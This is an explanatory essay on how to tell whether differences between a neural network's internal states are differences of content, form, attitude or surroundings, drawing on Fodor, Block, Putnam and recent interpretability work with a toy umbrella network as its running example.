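# Form or content: how to classify differences between the internal states of a neural network

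## What carries a representation and what it is about

The numerals "7" and "VII" name the same number, but they call for different steps in written multiplication. To multiply 12 by 7 in Arabic numerals, one recalls that 7 times 2 is 14, writes the 4 and carries the 1, then recalls that 7 times 1 is 7, adds the carried 1 and writes 8 in front of the 4 to get 84. To multiply XII by VII, one can multiply each symbol in one numeral by each symbol in the other. X times V is L, X times I is X (twice), I times V is V (twice), and I times I is I (four times). This gives L, XX, VV and IIII. The two Vs make another X and IIII becomes IV, so the answer is LXXXIV. Both methods multiply the same numbers and get the same result, but the Roman method uses no columns or carrying.

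A similar puzzle comes up about minds and artificial neural networks. A neural network is a program made of many simple numerical units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections between them. When two internal states of a mind or network have different effects, they may represent different things, or they may represent the same thing by different means, as the two numerals do. Philosophers and machine-learning researchers have both worked on telling these cases apart, mostly using different vocabularies.

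In *Vision* (1982), the vision scientist David Marr used numerals to show that a notation makes some information easy to see and other information hard to see. Thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals and 100101 in binary. It is easy to see whether a number is a power of ten in Arabic notation, and whether it is a power of two in binary. Marr also thought Roman numerals were so bad for multiplication that they were largely to blame for the state of Roman mathematics. That claim is doubtful, because Schlimm and Neth, in *Modeling ancient and modern arithmetic practices* (2008), modelled addition and multiplication in both Roman and Arabic numerals and found them computationally similar, with tradeoffs between the notation, the algorithm and the external aids available. Numerals are therefore a much safer example of a difference in steps than of a difference in difficulty.

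### Vehicle and content

The *vehicle* of a representation is the physical or computational item that carries it. The *content* is what the representation is about, or what would have to be true for it to be correct. On a road map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the layout of the roads is the content. A vehicle need not have anything in common with its content, since the word "red" is about red even when it is printed in black ink.

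Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, apply this distinction to neural networks. They define vehicles as the things inside a network that act on one another and produce its output. Contents are the outside conditions, such as objects, properties or relations, that make sense of this activity. They think the distinction is overdue in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks work internally, because researchers there use the word "feature" for both vehicles and contents. An earlier post by Williams, *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, collects examples, including a well-known paper on image classifiers that uses "feature" both for parts of the network connected by weights and for the heads and whiskers of animals in photographs. The ambiguity matters because finding out whether a vision model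 represents dogs or merely fluffy things (a question about content) may well need a different experiment from finding out which layer or unit does the representing (a question about vehicles).

What gives a vehicle its content is disputed. Correlation alone cannot settle the question, because a horse seen in poor light can trigger the state that dogs usually trigger, a point Landau and Keren (2026) recall from the philosopher Jerry Fodor in *The Concept of Representation in ML*. A neutral term is therefore useful. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, call any measured state of a system an "internal state", whether or not it turns out to represent anything.

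### Form and format

A vehicle's *form* is its type within its system. A type is a repeatable kind and a token is one occurrence of it, so "77" contains two tokens of one type. Vehicles that look different can have the same form. For example, a red 7 and a black 7 have the same form in arithmetic because no rule of arithmetic depends on colour. Clock faces often have IIII where books have IV. These two Roman numerals differ in form, although they belong to the same system and have the same content.

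*Format* is the kind of system a vehicle belongs to. A dot seven units along a number line has the same content as "7" but a different format. Sentences and maps are the usual examples, and their formats differ in what one can do with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* gives the standard illustration that putting "not" in front of a sentence produces another sentence, but the negation of a map is not a map. Many cognitive scientists think that the mind uses several formats, perhaps one for perception, another for navigation, and a third for reasoning.

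The difference between "7" and "VII" could be classed as one of form or one of format. Lengnink and Schlimm, in *Learning and understanding numeral systems*, point out that in "505" the first 5 is worth 500 and the second is worth 5, whereas both Xs in "XX" are worth ten. Position affects a sign's value in Arabic numerals but not in the simple additive Roman system they describe, so one could reasonably call the two notations different formats. But both are strings of discrete signs with rules for combining them, and on that broader classification "7" and "VII" share a format and differ in form. How finely to divide formats is partly a choice, and it is better to state that choice than to blur the distinction between "form" and "format".

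### Attitude and causal role

Suppose Mary believes that there is orange juice in the refrigerator, and her brother only hopes that there is. Their states have the same content but differ in *attitude*, the way each of them holds that content. Philosophers sometimes speak of a "belief box" and a "desire box". Putting a representation in the belief box just means using it as one uses beliefs, for instance as a premise in reasoning, and doesn't imply that it is stored in a particular place.

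A state's *causal role* is what typically produces it and what it produces, given the other states present. Mary's belief typically comes from seeing the carton. If she also wants juice, the belief leads her to go to the refrigerator, and if she doesn't, she stays in her chair. Because a state's effects depend on the other states present, a state that led someone to cross the kitchen on Monday may have the same causal role on Tuesday, even if it does nothing that day.

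Attitude and causal role are not wholly independent. Functionalists, who define mental states by what they do, hold that an attitude is a kind of causal role. On this view, a representation counts as believed because it combines with desires to produce action and with other beliefs to produce conclusions.

### Symbols and the language of thought

The language of thought hypothesis is the proposal that thinking takes place in an inner language, often called Mentalese. Fodor's book *The Language of Thought* (1975) revived it. Mentalese is supposed to have meaningful words that combine into sentences, whose meanings depend on the words and their arrangement. Reasoning moves from some of these sentences to others, so a thinker who holds *whales are mammals* and *Moby Dick is a whale* as beliefs comes to hold *Moby Dick is a mammal* too. Fodor added that the operations respond only to *syntax*,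 the properties that fix which symbol a token is and how symbols combine, described without mention of meaning. A rule that takes any sentence of the shape "P and Q" and yields "P" works the same way whether P is about whales or orange juice. With well-chosen rules, true premises lead to true conclusions even though no step responds to meaning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this was meant to show how a physical machine could be rational, and it persuaded many people. Tyler Burge and Christopher Peacocke, among others, hold that some mental computation is sensitive to meaning as well, and one can believe in mental sentences without believing that only their syntax affects mental computation.

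A trained network does not come with a list of its symbols, so an investigator has to find them, if there are any. Two terms will help with this, *marker* and *contextual modifier*, though neither is standard in the literature. A marker is an internal token type that one can pick out before assigning it any content. Scholars of an undeciphered script can likewise count a sign and record what appears next to it without knowing what it means. A *symbol* is a marker that has a content and can recur as a part of larger representations, as *whale* recurs in the two sentences about whales.

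A contextual modifier is a separable component that changes what a symbol does without replacing the symbol. In "−7", for example, the 7 is unchanged, but because of the minus sign, a person keeping a running total subtracts it instead of adding it. The position of the first 5 in "505" also changes what that digit contributes, but position is not a separable component. The term covers any kind of change, whether to the content of the whole, to the attitude, or to something else.

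### The internal states of a language model

A large language model produces text by repeatedly calculating what is likely to come next. Nearly all current ones are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer first splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. (This engineering sense of "token" is unrelated to the distinction between types and tokens.) Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (2026). The model then looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes a basic scheme in which the model adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text, though many designs bring in position at a later step.

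These vectors then pass through a stack of *layers*. In each layer, attention brings in information from the vectors at earlier positions, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron transforms each vector separately. Both add their output to the existing vector instead of replacing it. For example, the vector for "bank" starts out much the same in a text about rivers as in a text about loans, and the two become more different as attention brings in information from earlier words.

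The vector at one layer and one token position is an *activation*, or activation vector. The series of activations at one position, from the first layer to the last, is the residual stream. Researchers use these terms loosely, and *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) gives "hidden state", "activation vector" and "residual stream" as names for the same thing. An "internal state" of a language model usually means one or more of these vectors.

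An activation can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the vector, which means thousands of dimensions in a large model. A *direction* in this space is a fixed proportion among the numbers. For example, in two dimensions, the activation (3, 1) extends 2.6 along the direction (0.6, 0.8), which has length one. This distance is the sum of the products of the matching numbers, 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8. Adding twice the direction to the activation gives (4.2, 2.6), which extends 4.6 along the direction, two more than before. If the direction corresponds to a text being in French, the first calculation measures how French the text is, and the addition should make the state more French. A common way to estimate such a direction is to subtract the average activation on other texts from the average activation on French texts.

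*Reading* a state means computing something from it while the model runs undisturbed. *Altering* it means changing the activation and observing the effect on the output. Because each layer adds to what it receives, an alteration at one layer carries forward to all the later ones. *PatchLens* says that reading shows what the model represents and altering shows what it uses. The claim about reading is too strong, as the example of the badly lit horse shows. A successful reading shows only that information is present and that a given method can extract it. Baker and colleagues note that the eye's raw output already contains the information needed to tell one object from another, but a simple weighted sum could not extract it, so the brain has to process it further. (They call this a difference in "format", a narrower use of the word than the one above.) They also note that a system may not use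 information even when it is easy to extract and relevant to the task.

In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported using both kinds of technique to study what it calls the J-space, a set of internal patterns in its model Claude. Once the pattern for "France" is active there, Claude can give the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked the J-space, Claude still conversed normally but lost what Anthropic calls its higher-order cognitive functions. This is the company's account of its own model, but if it is right, one vehicle serves several tasks, which is roughly what one would hope to find in a symbol.

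### Where the vehicles might be

The obvious candidate for a vehicle is a single unit, the artificial counterpart of a neuron. Early work on image classifiers encouraged this idea with units that seemed to stand for *red* or *vertical edge*. But many units respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is *superposition*, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, define as a network's representing more features than it has dimensions. In the simplest model the activation is a weighted sum,

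$$h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_d w_d,$$

where each $w_i$ is a direction and each $f_i$ is the degree to which the matching feature is present. A space of two dimensions has room for only two perpendicular directions, and one of a thousand dimensions has room for a thousand. With more features than that, some directions must overlap, and a reading along one then picks up a little of the others. This matters less when few features are present at once.

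Units can also have mixed responses without superposition. Suppose two features have the directions (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7). Both units respond to both features, but the directions are perpendicular, so the features are easy to read separately. Someone looking at one unit at a time would miss how cleanly the features are separated.

This is why directions are a popular choice of vehicle. The claim that networks represent features as directions has a weak version, which covers some features, and a strong version, which covers nearly all. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) separates the two and lists ways that practice departs from the ideal: directions change from layer to layer or language to language, and moving further along one eventually stops increasing the effect. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation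 Steering* (2025) distinguishes three meanings of "linear": that a simple classifier can read a concept off the activation, that movement along a direction steers the output, and that the activation is a sum of such directions. Evidence for one of these is not automatically evidence for the others.

Other researchers prefer a larger vehicle, such as a *subspace*, which is everything one can reach by combining several directions, like a plane inside a room. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, found that functions which share the same units can still occupy separate subspaces. Removing one subspace from a language model affected its handling of syntax, and removing another affected its handling of meaning. In vision models, the split was between content and style. "Syntax" here means the grammar of the text the model is processing,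 not the syntax of the model's own internal symbols, if it has any. In the philosophical sense, then, this syntax is part of what the model represents.

Some vehicles may be curved. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) reports that a linear readout recovers an object's position on the celestial sphere in six of seven open-source models, with median errors as low as 12 to 21 degrees. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) divides the activation space into many local regions, each with its own few directions of variation. In brains, patterns of activity over time may also be vehicles. The nearest equivalent in a transformer is presumably a pattern spread over several token positions or layers, which no single activation vector contains.

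There may be no single right choice from this list. Williams and colleagues think it is a mistake to assume that a network has one true decomposition into parts, because different decompositions may suit different purposes, such as controlling its output or detecting deception. Finding the vehicle also does not settle its content. According to *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026), the directions that researchers find by reading and altering activations reflect the distribution of answers the model is disposed to give, and they match human concepts only to the extent that those answers do. On that view, a "French" direction could be a good vehicle even though researchers had given it the wrong content.

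## Four explanations of a difference in causal role

Suppose an investigator has identified the vehicles in a network and finds that two of the network's states have different effects. The states may differ in content, meaning they represent different things. They may have the same content but differ in form, like "7" and "VII". They may differ in attitude, as when one person believes what another only supposes. Or the state itself may be the same in both cases, and its effects may differ because other states are present. It can be hard to choose between these explanations, even in a very small network.

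The network takes in one sentence at a time and has four units, each of which is on (1) or off (0). Unit A is on when the sentence mentions rain, and unit B is on when the sentence is a supposition. The other two units are outputs. "Take an umbrella" is on when A − B is greater than 0.5, which happens only if A = 1 and B = 0. "List the consequences" is on when A is greater than 0.5, whatever the value of B.

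| Text | A | B | Take an umbrella | List the consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The shop is shut." | 0 | 0 | off | off |
| "Suppose the shop is shut." | 0 | 1 | off | off |
| "It is raining." | 1 | 0 | on | on |
| "Suppose it is raining." | 1 | 1 | off | on |

Both sentences about rain lead to a list of consequences, such as wet pavements, but only the plain statement leads to taking an umbrella, which is sensible because hypothetical rain doesn't make anyone wet. The states to compare are (A = 1, B = 0) and (A = 1, B = 1), or (1, 0) and (1, 1) for short.

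### One pair of states, four descriptions

The two states may differ in content. Perhaps (1, 0) represents that it is raining and (1, 1) represents that it might be. Evidence for this would be a difference in when the states are correct. If (1, 1) were an error whenever rain was impossible, the possibility of rain would be a good candidate for its content. It isn't enough that (1, 0) is an error on a dry day and (1, 1) is not, because (1, 1) could be a supposition that it is raining, and supposing something false is not an error.

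One could also say that both states represent rain, but with different symbols. A second network could have a unit R for statements of rain and a unit S for suppositions of rain, where R turns on both outputs and S turns on only the list. This network gives the same outputs as the original for every text, but its two rain states share no active unit, so it is natural to speak of two symbols. That is less natural for the original network, where A is on in both states and the list depends on A alone. Because the inputs and outputs are the same in both networks, evidence for a difference in form has to come from their internal organisation.

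In terms of attitude, the network believes that it is raining when it is in state (1, 0) and only supposes it in state (1, 1). A supposition supports inferences without leading to action, which is roughly the difference that B makes here. This description is much better if B works the same way for other contents. In a larger network, for example, "Suppose there is a fire" should produce a list of consequences but no call to the fire brigade. If B had this effect only on rain, "attitude" would be a strange word for it. Similarly, if every content had a pair of units like R and S, with the same difference in role, the pairs would look less like synonyms and more like one set of contents held in two ways.

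Finally, one could say that nothing about A differs. In both states, A turns on the list, and turns on the umbrella unless B is on, so strictly speaking A has the same causal role even though its effects differ. Evidence for this description would be that turning B off brings back the umbrella without any change to A, and that B also comes on at other times and has effects of its own.

A change in surroundings can easily look like a change in attitude. If all the connections stay the same but B comes on when the text says that the reader is staying indoors, the numbers in the table don't change. But the network now has two pieces of information, that it is raining and that the reader is staying indoors, rather than a supposition. The second makes an umbrella pointless. The two outputs can't distinguish this case from the original one, but further outputs could. For example, someone who stays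 indoors while it rains still closes the windows, unlike someone who merely supposes that it is raining.

Some of these descriptions are compatible because they concern different vehicles. For example, A can be the same state in new surroundings while the pair (1, 1) is a supposition and (1, 0) is a belief. But if A is the only rain symbol and is the same in both states, there can't also be two rain symbols that differ in form. It therefore helps to say which vehicle one is classifying.

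### If role helps to fix content

Whether the two states differ in content also depends on what content is. *Conceptual-role semantics* is the view that an expression gets its meaning, or part of it, from the way a thinker uses it in reasoning. In *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, Block (1986) describes an expression's conceptual role as its part in inference and deliberation, and more generally in connecting sensory input with behaviour. His example is an inner symbol, "→". If it means "if … then", then in a thinker who holds "Felix is a cat → Felix is an animal", adding "Felix is a cat" tends to produce "Felix is an animal", and adding "Felix is not an animal" tends to produce "Felix is not a cat". Asking whether Felix is an animal tends to start a search for "Felix is a cat".

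Conceptual role is only part of causal role. Block compares it to the culinary role of herring, which covers what they have to do with human dining and leaves out any amusement they give to penguins. Conceptual role similarly leaves out effects that have nothing to do with inference, decision and the like. Applied to the umbrella network, the argument for a difference in content is:

1. The content of a state is, at least in part, its conceptual role.
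2. The state (1, 0) leads to the decision to take an umbrella and (1, 1) does not, so they have different conceptual roles.
3. Therefore, the two states have different contents.

Premise 2 fits Block's definition, which includes decision making. But the premise is about the pairs, and A on its own has a single role. One could also resist the conclusion for the pairs. Block's account of "→" covers what happens when a thinker questions a sentence as well as when the thinker accepts it. One could likewise give "it is raining" a single role that covers both belief and supposition. The two states would then have the same content and differ in attitude. Conceptual-role semantics makes a difference in content more likely but doesn't guarantee one.

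A well-known objection is that the view leads to *holism*, on which every inference involving an expression contributes to its meaning. Fodor and Lepore, in *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role*, set out the reasoning as follows:

1. An expression's inferential relations make up at least part of its meaning.
2. There is no principled distinction between the inferential relations that make up its meaning and those that do not.
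3. Therefore, all of its inferential relations make up its meaning.

This would have odd results. Block (1993), in *Holism, Hyper-analyticity and Hyper-compositionality*, imagines that he infers "dangerous" from "rattling snake" and someone else does not. If every inference affects meaning, they mean different things by "snake", so they can't disagree about whether rattling snakes are dangerous, and no one can change their mind about it. In the umbrella network, a new connection from A to "cancel the picnic" would change what A represents, and slight retraining could change the content of nearly every state in a large network.

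Fodor and Lepore don't think this argument works, because the lack of a principled boundary does not show that everything falls on one side. Their own objection is about phrases. The meaning of "brown cow" depends on the meanings of "brown" and "cow" and how they combine. But someone who thinks brown cows are dangerous infers "dangerous" from "brown cow" without inferring it from "brown" or from "cow". The phrase's inferential role, unlike its meaning, does not seem to come from its words and how they combine, so the role can't be the meaning.

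Defenders of conceptual roles can answer both objections by saying that only part of the role counts. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics*, a word can keep its meaning while the people who use it and the places they use it change, and one response is to count only its use in inference. Block (in the 1986 paper) would also leave out differences in how long people take to reason. It is harder to decide which inferences count. An old suggestion is to count only *analytic* ones, which are valid because of meaning alone, such as, perhaps, the step from "cat" to "animal". Fodor and Lepore agree that this would solve the problem about phrases. But it relies on a distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact that, they say, hardly anyone has accepted since Quine criticised it. Block also thinks there are too few analytic inferences to distinguish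 the meanings of words such as "cat" and "dog". Cats are grown-up kittens and dogs are grown-up puppies, but if we set aside the words themselves, this doesn't tell us how the two meanings differ.

Block prefers other solutions. In the 1986 paper he suggests replacing sameness of meaning with degrees of similarity, much as decision theorists replaced all-or-nothing belief with degrees of belief. Fodor and Lepore reply that nobody has any idea how to do this. They ask whether, if meaning came in degrees, someone who knew "brown" and "cow" would only partly understand "brown cow". In the 1993 paper Block argues that every inference could count toward a word's role after all. If the role of "snake" includes "dangerous if rattling", then the role of "rattling snake" does follow from the roles of its words. He adds that conceptual role is best seen as a theory of only one part of meaning, the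 part inside the head. People can then still disagree about snakes, presumably because their words refer to the same animals. Pessin (1995), in *In Defense of Conceptual Holism*, also accepts holism, and argues that its problems arise in principle but can be avoided in practice.

One can reasonably reply that only some of the role counts, but then the verdict on the umbrella network depends on which parts count. If only inference counts, (1, 0) and (1, 1) have the same role, because both lead to the list of consequences. If decisions count too, the roles differ. The network's connections are the same either way. Anyone who infers a difference in content from a difference in role should therefore say which parts of the role count, preferably before seeing the results.

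### If content comes from the world

Fodor thought that a symbol's content comes from its relations to things outside the thinker. The simplest version of this idea is that a symbol means *dog* because dogs cause it. But the badly lit horse causes the same symbol, so this version doesn't explain why the symbol means *dog* rather than *dog or horse*. If it meant *dog or horse*, calling the horse a dog would not be a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* calls this the "disjunction problem". Fodor's solution, first published in *Psychosemantics* (1987), was that horses cause the symbol only because dogs do, whereas dogs would still cause it if horses did not. The encyclopedia covers several rivals to this theory and reports no general agreement that any of them works.

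Causal theories also have to explain which cause in a chain a symbol represents, and this matters for a network that receives only text. When someone sees a dog, the dog causes an image on the retina and the image helps to cause the symbol, so a theory has to explain why the symbol is about the dog and not the image. In the umbrella network, rain may lead someone to write the word "rain", which turns on A. A could represent rain, a mention of rain, or a string of four letters, and knowing that A is on when the text mentions rain isn't enough to decide which.

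Suppose that a causal theory can solve these problems and that A represents rain. Fodor's view then supports a different argument:

1. A symbol's content depends on its relations to things in the world, and its inferential role is no part of that content.
2. Mental processes respond to a symbol's syntax and do not respond to its content.
3. Therefore, two symbols with the same content can have different causal roles, and if attitudes and surrounding states are also the same, the difference must lie in form.

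Two names can work this way in someone who does not realise that they belong to the same person. In the original umbrella network, the conclusion does not require a difference in form, because B may supply a difference in attitude or surroundings. Form is more relevant to the second network, where R and S could both represent rain. Fodor would then have to treat them as two symbols with the same content, unless their different roles reflect a general difference between believing and supposing.

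On this view, content depends on the outside world but mental processes respond only to what is inside, so it is puzzling that thoughts so often have effects that suit their contents. Brook, in *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation*, traces the problem to computational properties being internal, since no internal property can guarantee a relation to something external. Fodor compared expecting such a guarantee to expecting that a person with ears must have siblings. For engineers, this means that finding a tidy computation in a network is not enough to show that the network's states are about the things that would make the computation useful.

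### The belief box

Fodor's account of attitudes fits his account of content. Pautz's *An Argument Against Fodorian Inner Sentence Theories of Belief and Desire* attributes to him the view that the belief box and the desire box both hold inner sentences, so believing and desiring are different uses of the same kind of vehicle. This view assumes that a sentence keeps its meaning as it moves between uses, even if it temporarily loses its normal connections to perception and behaviour. The assumption helps to explain error. For example, if someone comes to believe that an inanimate object is alive and starts to take care of it, we count the belief as false, which requires "alive" to have kept its meaning.

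Pautz notes that Fodor said little about what puts a sentence in the belief box, although Fodor and Lepore tentatively suggested that beliefs interact with desires in the way that some decision theory describes. Pautz illustrates this with a chimp that puts a stick down a hole to get termites. One of the chimp's inner sentences means that the stick will bring out the termites, and another means that the chimp will get termites. Together they cause an action that would satisfy the desire if the belief were true. By this standard, (1, 0) resembles a belief, because it leads to an action that makes sense if it is raining and one wants to stay dry.

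Supposition needs a use distinct from those of belief and desire. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* distinguishes beliefs, which are meant to fit the world, from desires, which the world is meant to fit. Dry weather makes a belief that it is raining false and leaves a desire for rain unsatisfied, but it has neither effect on a supposition that it is raining. One could add a "supposition box" whose sentences support inferences but do not guide action. The state (1, 1) would then be the same sentence in another box.

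Schwarz argues in *Mental content and functional role* that attitude and content are less separate than this suggests. Suppose a state makes people do whatever they believe will get them coffee. If role fixes only the attitude, the state's content could in principle be that horses can fly. But the state would then have the wrong effects for a desire that horses can fly and the wrong content for a desire for coffee. Schwarz concludes that there is no such state and that role must constrain content. This is a good argument against the view that role leaves content completely open, but it doesn't show that every difference in role is a difference in content. Schwarz also notes that behaviour alone leaves some of the content of attitudes unsettled.

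Pautz raises a different objection, using an example. A hungry subject without language gets cheese for pressing a button when two colour chips look different, and a shock for pressing it when they look the same. Shown a red chip and a green one, the subject presses the button. Its belief box contains the sentences "the colours are different" and "if I press when they are different, I will get cheese". On a later trial, a malfunction replaces "different" with "same" in both sentences. The two errors cancel out, and Pautz stipulates that the subject's experiences and dispositions to act are unchanged. If the sentences keep their meanings, the subject now believes that red and green look the same.

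Pautz finds this absurd and thinks that the subject still has the same belief in a different neural form. One might instead say that "same" briefly means *different* because of its new role, but Pautz doubts that such a theory could account for error. A defender of the belief box could also accept the strange result. The intuition against it is strong, but it concerns a malfunction so neat that nobody could notice it. The case is still useful because it turns a general disagreement about content into a specific choice about whether the difference is in form alone, as Pautz's verdict requires, or in content, as the theory he criticises implies.

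### When an attitude is a written tag

In the umbrella network, B marks contents as hypothetical, rather like a stamp on a page. The network with R and S has no such marker, so if S is a supposition, it is one only because of the outputs it activates. Both designs are compatible with the belief box, since whether a state is in a box depends on how the network uses it, not on where it is located.

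An attitude could therefore be a written tag if a separable component attached to many sentences and changed their use in the same way each time without changing their meanings. Such a tag would be a contextual modifier, but it couldn't be all there is to the attitude. Writing "believed" beside a sentence and then ignoring it does not produce a belief. The tag matters only because later processes treat tagged sentences differently, so it depends on a difference in use.

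The tag may also have a content. B is on when the text is a supposition, so perhaps it represents that fact. If the network could answer "Was that hypothetical?" and its answer depended on B, B would be a source of information about the text, and one could describe (1, 1) as a belief that the text supposes rain. If B only blocked the umbrella, there would be little reason to give it this content. B could also do both, representing the author's supposition and helping the network make the same supposition itself.

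### Twin Earth

Content can also differ when internal role is the same. Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet where the liquid that people call "water" is XYZ, a substance other than H₂O. In Block's retelling, a man on Earth and his exact physical duplicate on Twin Earth are each standing beside a swimming pool when they discover that their trousers are on fire. Both think "Water, thank God, puts out fires" and jump in. Their inner processes match at every step, but one is thinking about water and the other about XYZ.

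The same could be true of two copies of the umbrella network, one on each planet. On a causal theory, A would represent the rain of H₂O in one copy and the rain of XYZ in the other, if a network can refer to such things through text at all. Every row of the table would be the same for both copies. An experiment comparing only their activations and outputs would find no difference.

Block deals with these cases by dividing meaning into two parts. *Narrow* content depends only on what is inside the thinker and is the same in both men, which explains why they both jump. *Wide* content includes what their words refer to, and it differs between them. To argue that narrow content is needed, Block imagines a tour bus carrying travellers from both planets, with no relevant differences in their genes or in the stimulation their bodies have received. If psychologists classified beliefs only by wide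 content, they would have to attribute many differences between the travellers to something that had no effect on anyone's body, which Block calls a kind of action at a distance.

Fodor also argued that wide content adds nothing relevant to a person's causal powers, and that psychologists should not classify states by it. The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker objects that he allows other sciences to classify things by their relations. She thinks his arguments either fail to exclude wide content or exclude all relational properties. Fodor also had doubts about narrow content, and once accused Block of a "fallacy of subtraction", the assumption that something semantic is left once one takes away meaning's relation to the world. Block replies that this is a dispute about words, and that he is happy to call narrow content a determinant of meaning. But the choice of words affects how we classify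 a difference in internal role when reference stays the same. If narrow content counts as content, this can be a difference in content. Otherwise, Fodor's view attributes it to form.

In the Twin Earth case, the two men's words have the same role only if roles exclude everything outside the body. Gilbert Harman's version of conceptual-role semantics includes the objects that people perceive and act on, so the two words have different roles. Block tests this version with a traveller from Earth who lands in XYZ and radios home, "Surrounded by water." The message should be false, but the traveller is now perceiving XYZ. Harman therefore appeals to the substance that the traveller's word is normally connected with. Block suspects that the part of the role outside the body is then just a theory of reference under another name.

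## Sorting internal symbols into types

To say that two states differ in form, we need a rule for when two tokens are the same symbol. Readers learn such a rule for written numerals and can recognise a 7 in almost any handwriting, but there is no agreed rule for internal symbols. Schneider (2009) complained in *Lot, CTM, and the elephant in the room* that the language of thought programme describes thinking as processing symbols but still has no plausible account of what a mental symbol is. The obvious options are to sort tokens by their meaning, their physical make-up, or what they do.

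A rule for sorting symbols into types may work well for comparisons within one thinker but badly for comparisons between thinkers, or the reverse. We should be able to use it to determine whether Mary uses the same symbol for orange juice when she sees the carton as when she remembers it, and whether she and her brother use the same symbol.

### Sorting by meaning

The simplest rule is that two tokens are the same symbol if and only if they have the same content. This rule makes it easy for people to share symbols. If Jones and Smith both believe that snow is white, each has a token of the same mental sentence, however different their brains are. *On the Type/Token Relation of Mental Representations* (Aydede, 2000) explains why sharing matters. We explain behaviour with generalisations that cover many people, such as "people who are thirsty and believe they are thirsty tend to look for water",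 and these seem to require that many people can be in the same state. *The Explanatory Role of Intentional Content in Cognitive Science* (Knoll, 2015) argues that content also lets scientists sort states without relying on relations between the states, except in highly encapsulated processes, which draw on little information from elsewhere in the mind.

The rule has difficulty with cases where someone has two names for one thing, which philosophers call *Frege cases*, after Gottlob Frege. Someone who doesn't know that Cicero and Tully were the same Roman can believe that Cicero was an orator without believing that Tully was. If the content of a name is just the person it refers to, the two names have the same content and count as one symbol. The difference between the two beliefs is then hard to explain.

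Aydede's examples show how much psychology would lose by merging symbols that refer to the same thing. Sons generally avoid marrying their mothers, and people who want something and think they can bring it about generally try to. Oedipus wanted to avoid marrying his mother and thought he could, yet he set out to marry Jocasta, who was his mother. Or suppose the members of a small community think woodchucks are dangerous but groundhogs are not, although these are the same animal. They avoid the animal only when they think of it as a woodchuck, so a psychologist who merges the two symbols can't predict when they will avoid it.

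In *The Elm and the Expert* (1994), Fodor replied that Frege cases are exceptions of the sort that any generalisation in psychology has, because people usually know that two names refer to the same thing when something important depends on it. *The Language of Thought*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a book by Schneider, gives good reasons to doubt this. Many mathematical identities took a great deal of work to discover. Even someone who knows that equilateral triangles are always equiangular, and vice versa, can notice that a triangle is equilateral without noticing that it is equiangular. Such cases seem much too common to be exceptions.

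Another reply is to define content more finely, so that it includes how a thinker uses a name as well as what the name refers to. "Cicero" and "Tully" then differ in content. But comparing contents now requires comparing uses, which makes the rule a version of sorting by role.

Sorting by meaning also makes it impossible for two symbols to differ in form alone. If tokens with the same content are always the same symbol, two symbols can never have the same content, so "7" and "VII" would be one symbol. Investigators couldn't pick out markers first and ask about their content later, either. Schneider makes the related complaint that it is circular to explain meaning as a relation between symbols and the world if the symbols already depend on meaning. Her reviewer replies that a successful reduction of meaning to physical facts would remove the circle. There is nothing mysterious, for example,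 about distinguishing thermometers from barometers by what they respond to.

### Sorting by physical make-up

One could instead say that tokens are the same symbol if they have the same physical properties. This separates form from content cleanly, because an investigator can compare two patterns of activity without knowing what either means. The properties can be fairly abstract. Aydede points out that a letter A can have the same shape in sand and in wax.

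The main objection is that brains differ. Rupert notes in *Frege's puzzle and Frege cases* that the number of neurons and their connections vary so much that two people are very unlikely to share the relevant structures. A more abstract description of the brain may not help. Some researchers describe the mind as a dynamical system, in which a symbol could be an attractor, a pattern into which activity tends to settle. But a person's attractors depend on innate traits and past experience, so they probably vary between people too.

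A defender can reply that the rule is only for comparing tokens within one person. Fodor used it this way when he suggested that a physical difference might distinguish Oedipus's symbol for Jocasta from his symbol for his mother. But even within one person, the neurons involved change over the years. Rupert's solution is to add causal ancestry to the rule. If a group of neurons that fire together gradually loses some members and gains others, the later group descends from the earlier one and can count as the same symbol.

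The physical rule is easier to apply to an artificial network, because its connections stay fixed once training stops. An investigator can check whether the same direction at the same layer is active on two inputs, but must still decide which physical differences matter. Suppose an activation extends 2 along a direction on one input and 2.1 on another. We can ignore the difference, as we ignore the colour of a 7, if nothing later in the network depends on it. That condition concerns what the state does, so applying the physical rule requires some information about the state's role.

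### Sorting by role

Fodor proposed a test of this kind in the same 1994 book, using an imagined machine that reads and writes marks on a tape. Two marks belong to the same type if swapping one for the other would leave the machine in the same output state, whatever operation it was performing. A further clause covers marks that lead to outputs of the same type. Red and black 7s pass the test if the machine's operations don't depend on colour. "Cicero" and "Tully" fail it in anyone whose answer to a question would depend on which name it used. In the umbrella network, A = 1 is the same symbol in a plain statement about rain and in a supposition about it, because moving it between the two would change nothing.

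Schneider defends a demanding version of the idea. As Schneider and Katz (2011), in *Rethinking the language of thought*, explain it, a symbol's type depends on its role in the algorithms of the *central system*, the part of the mind that integrates information from different senses and produces complex, creative thought. They report three arguments:

1. The classical theory of computation, on which the language of thought relies, already sorts basic symbols by role.
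2. Without this way of sorting symbols, thinking could not be symbolic at all.
3. Cognitive science needs a category defined by total computational role. Without one, either its explanations will be incomplete or its generalisations will have counterexamples.

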